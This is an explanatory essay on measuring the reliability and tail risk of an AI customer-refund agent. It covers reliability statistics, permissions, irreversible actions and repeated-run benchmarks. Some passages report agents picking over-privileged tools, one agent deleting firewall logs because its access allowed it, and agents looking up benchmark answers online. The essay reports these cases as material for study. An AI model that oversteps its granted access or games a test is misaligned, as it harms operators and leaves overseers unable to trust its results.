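A tenfold extension is still far short of a billion hours. *Bootstrapping* closes the gap in stages, starting with a lower requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that only a few aircraft of a new type are in service in the first year, so the makers might need confidence for only 100,000 hours. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. A first year without failures then supports confidence for more hours in the second year, when more aircraft are in service, and so on.

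Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet of vehicles can grow. With prior confidence of about 92 percent, each hour of safe operation supports roughly five more with 95 percent confidence. If the number of vehicles stays the same, two safe months justify another ten. If the fleet grows steadily, a safe year supports only about another year and five months, because the later months involve many more vehicles. A single accident destroys this confidence. In aviation, airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators can order corrections or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

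The method also depends heavily on whether the prior confidence is justified. Strigini (2025) illustrated this in a talk with an assessor who is 90 percent sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but concedes that it might otherwise fail once in 100. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 1,000 per mission, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the assessor is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which the assessment before operation was badly wrong.

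### Why an agent gets little of this benefit

Inspecting the refund agent can't justify anything close to 95 percent confidence that it has no dangerous fault. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, attributes this to machine learning itself, which gives assessors only training data to go on. A more basic difficulty is that two runs on the same message can differ, so many ordinary messages probably carry a small chance of severe failure. If so, the claim of no dangerous fault is false, and no amount of inspection could support it.

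Bishop and colleagues offer the weaker claim that such systems have a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. In their example, the makers of a self-driving car have 80 percent confidence, based on laboratory tests, simulation and experience with similar vehicles, that it causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. This would let them extend a safe period of road testing about threefold, at 90 percent confidence, but only in the early stages. The retailer could look for similar evidence about its agent, but it would need a lot, and it couldn't count the same test runs towards both its prior confidence and the test itself.

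Even a generous prior may not help much. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million failure-free miles needed for self-driving cars fall to 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target. Few people could justify that much confidence in a learned system.

High confidence is easier to justify for a small program that runs beside the agent. Bertolino and Strigini consider more than 90 percent confidence plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, or for a claim about one specific kind of failure. A few lines of code that block any refund larger than the price paid would qualify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The confidence applies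 only to what the code checks, so the agent could still refund the correct price to a fraudster.

### Koopman's criticism of bootstrapping

Without prior confidence, the retailer might still hope to expand gradually, handling a few hundred requests in the first week and more each week. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to this kind of plan, known as bootstrapping. In his talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he argues that testing cars on the road with no driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping does not make it safe.

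By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, small steps don't solve the problem. Suppose the retailer knows nothing about the agent beforehand and wants a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage without a severe failure. After n clean runs, the next stage can add only about 5 percent more runs. The retailer would need 47 such stages to complete another 10n runs, and its chance of getting through all of them without a severe failure would be 9 percent, the same as in a single step. Small steps let the retailer stop after the first severe failure, but they don't prevent that failure.

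Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Koopman about bootstrapping from tests and experience alone. They say he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, but his talk lists arguments that a system is "probably perfect" among the schemes that won't work as people hope. They also concede his point that the first users bear more risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is low enough at every stage and safe operation reduces it further.

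A retailer with no justified prior can't give that reply. Unlike a car maker, though, it can make its early failures cheap. If ordinary code limits the agent to orders below $100 and a fixed daily total, the retailer can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose while it learns.

### The assumptions behind the figures

Every figure so far depends on four assumptions: the test requests come from the operational profile, the oracle is correct, the runs are independent and the system stays the same. All four are doubtful for the refund agent.

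A random sample of today's requests is a poor guide to what fraudsters will send tomorrow. The sample may not include the one sentence that makes the agent pay twice. If somebody discovers that sentence and posts it online, hundreds of people may send it the following week, and a failure too rare to appear in the test becomes common. Evidence from one setting can sometimes still be useful in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer adverse situations. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old area to 200 from the new one raised confidence from 84 to about 90 percent. This depends on the new setting probably being no more dangerous than the old one, whereas the retailer's move from a form to free text makes its setting more dangerous.

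The oracle's errors weaken the result by an amount that is easy to calculate. If it detects only half of severe failures, 3,000 runs with no alarm support a limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. In Mohammadi's tests, the oracle caught most of the invented promises only once in 42 attempts. At that rate, 3,000 runs without an alarm would support a limit of only about one in 24 for such promises.

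Sometimes the right answer is hard to establish even afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The retailer has a similar problem with fraud, since a fraudster who receives a refund won't complain. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. The retailer should at least record wrong payments separately from wrong refusals.

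Test runs aren't independent if the requests resemble each other too closely. Suppose the retailer's testers write 300 messages and have a language model produce ten versions of each. If all ten versions of a message tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than 300 would, and they support a limit on the failure rate of about one in 100. Runs are also linked if the agent keeps notes on customers, because one wrong note can spoil many later decisions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to related tests, but someone still has to judge how closely related they are.

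The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for long. Besides receiving model updates, the retailer will sometimes change its refund policy or add a tool. Bishop and colleagues allow an owner to keep the evidence from an earlier version if the owner can show convincingly that the change made nothing worse, which is seldom possible with an agent. If the retailer changes something important every month and restarts the count each time, its live traffic will never provide more than about 83,000 runs of the same system. Even if none of those runs fails severely, they support an upper limit of about one severe failure in 28,000 runs, which would still allow 36 a year.

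## Why a better average can carry more risk

Whether the retailer could tolerate 36 severe failures a year depends on how much damage each one does. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe risk as a list of things that can go wrong, each with its probability and the damage it would do.

Engineers often reduce the list to one number, the *expected loss*, by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results. This is the average loss per request over a very long run. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, treats it as one of several measures analysts can derive from Kaplan and Garrick's list.

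### Expected loss at the refund desk

Suppose the rules engine gets 2 percent of requests wrong and the agent gets only 0.5 percent wrong, with each error costing $20. But the agent also has a tool meant for product recalls, which refunds every buyer of an item at once. In one run in 100,000, a customer writes something like "everyone who bought this kettle deserves their money back", and the agent pays about 2,600 people $38 each, which costs the retailer roughly $100,000.

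| Failure | Frequency | Cost of each | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, ordinary error | 1 in 50 | $20 | $0.40 |
| Agent, ordinary error | 1 in 200 | $20 | $0.10 |
| Agent, bulk refund | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1.00 |

The agent loses an average of $1.10 per request. It makes a quarter as many errors as the engine but loses almost three times as much money. Over a year of one million requests, the engine loses $400,000 and the agent loses $1.1 million, $1 million of it in ten runs.

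The table contains only failures that somebody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a line for all the others and estimating its probability partly from how long the system has run without a surprise. If the engine has run for 15 years, the retailer can justify a low probability for that line, but a new agent has no such record.

### What a test would show

The retailer tests the agent on 10,000 requests. The chance that no bulk refund occurs is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 percent. If none occurs, the testers see about 50 errors costing $1,000. The engine would have made about 200 errors costing $4,000, so the agent looks four times better by both measures.

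The remaining 10 percent of tests usually include one bulk refund, which raises the measured loss to $10.10 per request, about nine times the true figure of $1.10. A test of this size can't produce a result close to the true figure.

The agent's lower rate of ordinary errors saves $0.30 per request. Since a bulk refund costs $100,000, the agent breaks even at three bulk refunds per million requests. By the 3/p rule, the retailer would need about a million runs without a bulk refund to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this limit. It can collect only 83,000 runs between monthly changes to the agent. Even if none of those runs produced a bulk refund, the cost of bulk refunds could still average about $3.60 per request.

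The retailer can also reduce the damage. If the worst possible run cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, the break-even rate would be three in 10,000, and 10,000 clean runs would be enough.

### Permissions

The rules engine can only pay a request, refuse it or send it to staff, so the most it can lose on one request is the price of one item. The worst error an agent can make depends on what its tools allow it to do.

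Programs often have more permissions than they need, too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites research that found excessive permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a service for storing and building software. It adds that most such permissions are never used, which is one reason they persist. A program uses a permission only if a line of code requires it, although Knight Capital's forgotten function shows that an old line can come back into use. An agent chooses among all its tools in every run, so an unnecessary permission is far more likely to be used.

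*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose needlessly powerful tools. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had six tools, all sufficient for the task, but three gave it more access or authority than it needed. Six of the 11 models used one of these three in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10 percent.

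The researchers also made the narrower tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A refund agent might turn to the recall tool because the ordinary refund tool was down for a minute. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the study measured which tools they chose, not how much damage resulted.

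*FORTIS* (2026) found a pattern even closer to the kettle example. When a request involved several items, models tended to pick a tool that covered many resources, even though they could have used a narrower tool several times. This happened under ordinary conditions, without an attacker.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one scenario, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which may be evidence of an attack, because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which may exclude unattended refunds.

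### Actions that nobody can undo

An error costs less if someone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Somebody saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A refund fails the second condition once the money reaches the customer's bank account, and an email fails the third once someone reads it.

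Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the safest class, which includes tools that only read data, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with only about half, and most of his changes moved tools to less reversible classes.

Even a good backup may not be enough to undo an agent's mistakes. In one database experiment, undoing the agent's work by deleting the table it had created also erased a row that someone had added later. If the retailer restored last night's database to remove 2,600 mistaken refunds, it would lose today's orders and still not recover the money.

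Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude made these classifications from limited information. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Refund agents pay out money, which may be harder to recover. Anthropic also warns that its averages may hide riskier uses.

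### Speed and many copies

A clerk who needs two minutes per refund would take about two weeks of full-time work to pay 2,600 people by mistake, and a colleague would probably notice. The agent can make the same mistake with one tool call. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to an American standards body, says that ways to undo actions are especially important in automated work because no person is there to catch an error before it takes effect.

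The retailer will also run many copies of the agent at once, all based on the same model. Perhaps one or two out of 50 clerks would misunderstand a strangely worded message, but a message that misleads one copy of the agent is likely to mislead many of the others. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together for the same reason.

The same weakness can also affect many companies at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor at the Bank, said in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify market volatility. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, British financial firms had not yet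 adopted agents in a way that would threaten the whole system, though the committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast.

Programs are also fast, and their copies are identical. Suppose a programmer accidentally deletes the restocking fee, and 400,000 customers a year return a $40 item because they changed their minds. The engine overpays each of them by $4, or $1.6 million a year in total, which is more than the agent loses. But this error would probably be found sooner. It affects every request of that kind, so a single test would expose it, as would the first day's accounts. The agent's bulk refund might not occur until the 100,000th request.

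### The case for judging by the average

Keeping the old system also carries risk. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic who distrusts every safety analysis of nuclear reactors because no analysis can include every scenario. They accept the point but reply that it applies equally to any alternative to reactors. They also argue that nobody can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable without considering the costs and benefits that come with it.

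Savings on staff time could change the decision for the refund desk. The engine sends about 200,000 requests a year to staff. If each takes $4 of staff time and the agent could handle them all, the retailer would save $0.80 per request, averaged over all requests. That is more than the extra $0.70 per request it expects to lose through errors. The break-even rate for bulk refunds would then rise from 3 to 11 per million.

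The argument for choosing the system with the better average is stronger when lives are at stake. Suppose errors in a medical program cause 200 deaths a year. An agent would cause 50, plus a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that kills 100 people at once, for an average of 60 deaths a year. A health minister who rejects the agent for fear of the disaster accepts 140 additional deaths in an average year. A disaster could do further harm, such as destroying trust in hospitals, but that harm would have to be very large to outweigh 140 lives. The argument is weaker in its reliance on the one-in-ten figure, because ordinary testing may not provide the evidence the minister would need for it.

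Small losses average out. If the engine's errors are independent, its yearly total will be within about $6,000 of $400,000 in 19 years out of 20. The retailer can budget for that loss and compensate the customers it wrongly refused. The agent's ten expected bulk refunds are much less predictable. Even if they are independent, the yearly total could easily be $600,000 above or below the average, and if customers share the sentence that triggers them, it could be far higher.

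The average is a good basis for a decision when each loss is small for whoever bears it, failures do not cluster, and money or a correction can repair the harm. The decision-maker also needs enough data to estimate the average, including the effect of any rare failures that contribute much to it.

### Ruinous losses

Even a correctly estimated average is sometimes a poor guide. For example, a small shop with 10,000 refund requests a year might consider a better agent, which makes a $100,000 mistake only once in a million runs. The agent's expected loss is $0.20 per request, half the engine's, so the shop would save an average of $2,000 a year. But it would also have a 1 percent chance each year of a loss that would close it, or nearly 10 percent over a decade. The owner could reasonably refuse to use the agent, because a bankrupt shop can't recover its losses from later savings. People buy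 insurance for the same reason, even though the premiums exceed the average payout.

An insurer could make the agent affordable by spreading the risk over thousands of shops, but only if the shops don't all suffer the same failure in the same week. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) add in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

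Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They prefer this to defining risk as probability times consequence, which would equate a frequent small loss with a rare disaster. At the refund desk, the engine is more likely to lose at least $20 on a request, but only the agent can lose $100,000. Their curves therefore cross, and neither system is riskier at every amount of loss.

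*Conditional value at risk* summarises the dangerous end of such a curve. It builds on an older measure, value at risk, which at the 99 percent level is the smallest amount that the loss will stay within at least 99 percent of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average of the losses beyond that amount, roughly the average over the worst 1 percent of cases. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it for losses that vary continuously, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to cases like this one, where only a few amounts are possible.

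In a year of a million requests, the worst 1 percent are 10,000 requests. The engine loses $20 on each, so its conditional value at risk is $20. The agent's worst 10,000 consist of ten bulk refunds, 5,000 ordinary errors and 4,990 requests with no loss. Together they cost $1.1 million, an average of $110 per request.

| Measure, per request | Engine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.40 | $1.10 |
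| Value at risk, 99% | $20 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | $20 | $110 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99.9% | $20 | $1,020 |

The agent scores better on value at risk because more than 99 percent of its runs lose nothing, and the measure does not reflect how bad the remaining runs are. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, even within the tail.

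None of these measures makes up for missing data. If the retailer calculated conditional value at risk from a test of 10,000 requests in which no bulk refund occurred, the agent's worst 100 runs would contain about 50 errors of $20 each. The result would be $10, half the engine's figure.

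## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Sending the agent 10,000 different requests once each shows testers how often it fails, but not whether it would fail on the same requests tomorrow. They have to run the agent several times on each request to learn that, and the result affects which failures the retailer can find and remove before launch.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 90 percent of runs. The gift-card agent always fails on orders paid for partly with a gift card, which make up a tenth of its tasks, and always succeeds on the rest. The random agent has a 10 percent chance of failing on any task.

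The measure *pass^k* distinguishes the two agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The gift-card agent handles nine tenths of tasks correctly every time, so its pass^8 is 90 percent. The random agent's is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. Developers often report *pass@k* instead, which is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The random agent's pass@8 is almost 100 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but not a retailer, who can't choose among eight attempts after the agent has paid a refund.

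Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed about 60 percent of the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent.

Over a year, each refund agent would get about 100,000 of the million requests wrong, so a higher pass^k doesn't by itself mean fewer errors. The consistent agent's errors are easier to deal with, because testers would soon notice the problem with gift cards, and one line of code could send those orders to staff. The random agent's errors have no such pattern, and a fraudster whose claim it accepts one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of being paid within ten attempts. However, anyone who learns how to exploit the gift-card fault can do so every time.

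### Fifteen models, run repeatedly

Rabanser and colleagues tested how closely real agents resemble either type. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165 questions of GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The second was 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline customer-service tasks. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

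The researchers had each agent attempt each task five times under identical conditions. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

*Outcome consistency* is calculated from p̂, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The agent scores (2p̂ − 1)² on each task, and its overall score is the average across all tasks. It scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. The gift-card agent would score 1, and the random agent would score about 0.64 over many runs.

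An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that scored a task 0 if its runs disagreed at all. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it. Consistency scores quoted from the earlier version are therefore too low.

Princeton also publishes detailed scores for individual models, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

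| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

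These percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 runs in total, but not five runs of each. If Princeton did use three runs, the consistency scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The success rate almost quadrupled between the oldest model and the newest, while the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance.

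The same arithmetic shows that GPT-5.5 failed two or three tasks every time and five others some of the time, so it combined the failure patterns of the gift-card agent and the random agent. Its pass^3 was about 70 percent.

Consistency was lower on GAIA's open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.61 there, against 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. These overall scores also reflect how much the agent's steps and costs vary. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

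The researchers compared runs by how often each type of action occurred and by how many changes were needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. The order can matter a great deal for a refund agent, because an eligibility check can't prevent a wrong refund once the money has been sent.

The agents' use of time, money and other resources also varied between runs. For four Gemini models tested on GAIA, the scores on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google correspond to a typical variation of 31 to 45 percent around the average. A retailer could tolerate this more easily than inconsistent refunds, but it would make the agent harder to budget for.

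### Rewording, faults and new formats

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and capped the result at 1. The changes came in three kinds:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.
- The test software renamed data fields and tool settings and changed the format of dates and times, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
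- It injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls, with a probability of 20 percent per call.

Most models scored close to 1 for faults and new formats, but the fault test was milder than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees the error, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. Only about one injected fault in ten reaches the agent, so roughly 2 percent of its calls fail. An hour-long payment service outage would be a much harder test for a refund agent.

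Rewording separated the models more clearly. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69 percent of its accuracy, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88 percent. Most leading models lost less accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to its small set of tools, which gives an agent few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search. The refund desk resembles τ-bench in this respect as long as its agent has only a few narrow tools.

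### What an agent knows about its own errors

After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then judged the ratings in two ways.

*Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The researchers grouped the runs by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with each gap weighted by group size. *Discrimination* measures whether confidence is higher after successful runs than after failed ones. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

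An agent can be well calibrated but bad at telling its successful runs from its failed ones, or the reverse. If it reports 80 percent confidence after every run and succeeds in 80 percent of them, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

Recent models have moved somewhat in this direction. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.72. Even so, for most models on τ-bench, discarding the least confident runs left the remaining runs hardly more accurate than discarding runs at random did.

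The retailer needs good discrimination if it wants the agent to hand uncertain cases to people. It would also need the rating before the agent pays a refund, whereas Rabanser and colleagues asked for it after the task was over.

### Why safety has its own score

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On the airline desk these included changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check and giving in to a customer's pressure. Each run with a violation received a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. The safety score is

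1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs).

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6.4 percent. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, so its score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. An average above 0.5 means that at least one violation received the highest severity. In all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the error a refund desk most needs to avoid.

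Rabanser and colleagues average only consistency, predictability and robustness in their overall reliability figure. They leave out the safety score and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, so that rare catastrophes don't disappear in an average. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and causes a disaster in the hundredth would score 0.99, which is better than GPT-5.5's score. A disaster also counts only four times as much as a minor violation. The retailer would learn more from reading every run in which the judge found a severe violation.

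The experiment is also far too small to set a useful upper limit on the rate of severe failures. If none had occurred in 78 independent runs, the 3/p rule would give an upper limit of only about one in 26. Researchers have other methods for estimating rates too low to observe directly.

The paper lists further limits. It used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might produce different results. It relied on a language model to judge safety and didn't study deliberate attacks. It also set the temperature to zero where possible, which removes one source of variation and may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

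Princeton researchers found three ways their agents could get the answers to the GAIA test, including looking them up on websites that host copies of it. They blocked all three before the final version.

### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues report that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On GAIA, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues accept that improving capability would be enough if it made models perfectly accurate, because a model that never fails is perfectly consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. But they say that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the gift-card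 agent and the random agent do.

The reply is convincing, but how far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the measure. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 79.5 percent for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. The reliability gain is smaller in absolute terms, but it closed 63 percent of the gap to a perfect score, not far below the 74 percent for accuracy. The evidence that reliability has barely improved is much stronger on GAIA.

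The overall score isn't fully separate from accuracy either. Its predictability component is the Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 for failure, 1 for success). If an agent always claims complete confidence, this score equals its accuracy, so its predictability score would rise with every gain in accuracy even though it never learned to recognise an error.

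In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still covered the same 15 models and listed Claude Opus 4.8 as not yet evaluated. Newer models may well be more consistent. The retailer can test their consistency on its own task by running a few hundred typical requests five times each, which costs little compared with a wrong decision about the replacement.

### Why identical messages lead to different runs

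Much of the variation between runs comes from the random sampling of each *token*, a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same message should produce the same reply.

In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. They round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

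A model's calculations contain an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes messages from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers. The refund agent's calculation may therefore give a very slightly different result at noon than at midnight because more people are using the service at noon. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

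He asked one large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". He then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

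A retailer that runs its own model could use this fix, but one that rents a model usually can't control how the provider's servers add numbers. Users also can't set the temperature on many reasoning models. An agent's surroundings also change between runs, for instance when a search returns different results or an item sells out.

Identical outputs would let the retailer's engineers replay a failed run exactly and study it, but the agent could still give the same wrong refund every time. Two customers with cracked kettle lids will hardly ever send exactly the same message, and the agent may still treat them differently because of the wording. Testers therefore need to repeat each task in different words, even if the agent always gives the same output for the same message.

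### Runs that wander off the usual path

A tiny difference early in a run may grow as the agent takes more steps. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied this in data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and computing tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Twenty-two models had attempted each task three times.

Lee had results from all three runs for 2,286 combinations of a model and a task. The model succeeded all three times in 286 of them, failed all three times in 1,485 and had mixed results in 515. It therefore succeeded at least once in 35 percent of combinations but every time in only 12.5 percent. In most combinations where the model succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once.

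To find out what distinguished good runs from bad ones, Lee defined a usual set of tools for each task: those used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. He scored each run by dividing the number of tools it shared with the usual set by the number of different tools in the run and the usual set combined. Suppose the usual set for a refund task is customer lookup, order lookup, policy search, eligibility check and refund. A run that skips the eligibility check but uses the other four tools and the recall tool shares four of the six tools in total, so it scores 0.67.

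Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The gap was not detectable in the first half of the run and became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. After an agent called an unusual tool, the probability that its next call would also be unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, more than double the normal rate.

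Lee concludes that runs fail because they drift gradually from the usual path. The data are consistent with this, but also with drift being a symptom of failure instead of its cause. For example, an agent that misreads an order number may be bound to fail from that moment, and may then try unusual tools because nothing is working. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task doesn't rule this out.

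A symptom of failure can still be useful as a warning. Lee estimates that if a monitor checked each run three quarters of the way through and restarted the lowest-scoring third, the restarted runs would succeed 8.8 percentage points more often, a gain of about three points across all monitored runs. At the refund desk, the monitor would have to act before the agent issued a refund, because restarting the run afterward could pay the customer twice. It would also miss many costly errors. For example, it wouldn't catch an agent that refunded $380 instead of $38, because the agent would have used the right tools.

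### Longer tasks

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to ruin it. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal error, an agent completes 95 percent of five-step tasks, 82 percent of 20-step tasks and 37 percent of 100-step tasks. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so real tasks don't follow this rule exactly.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to have a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is defined in the same way and is always shorter.

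The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this decline in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In it, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is a *constant hazard*, and it makes success fall the way a radioactive substance decays. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Other horizons follow directly:

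| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/70 |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 |

Under this model, an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks could do only about seven minutes of work with 99 percent reliability.

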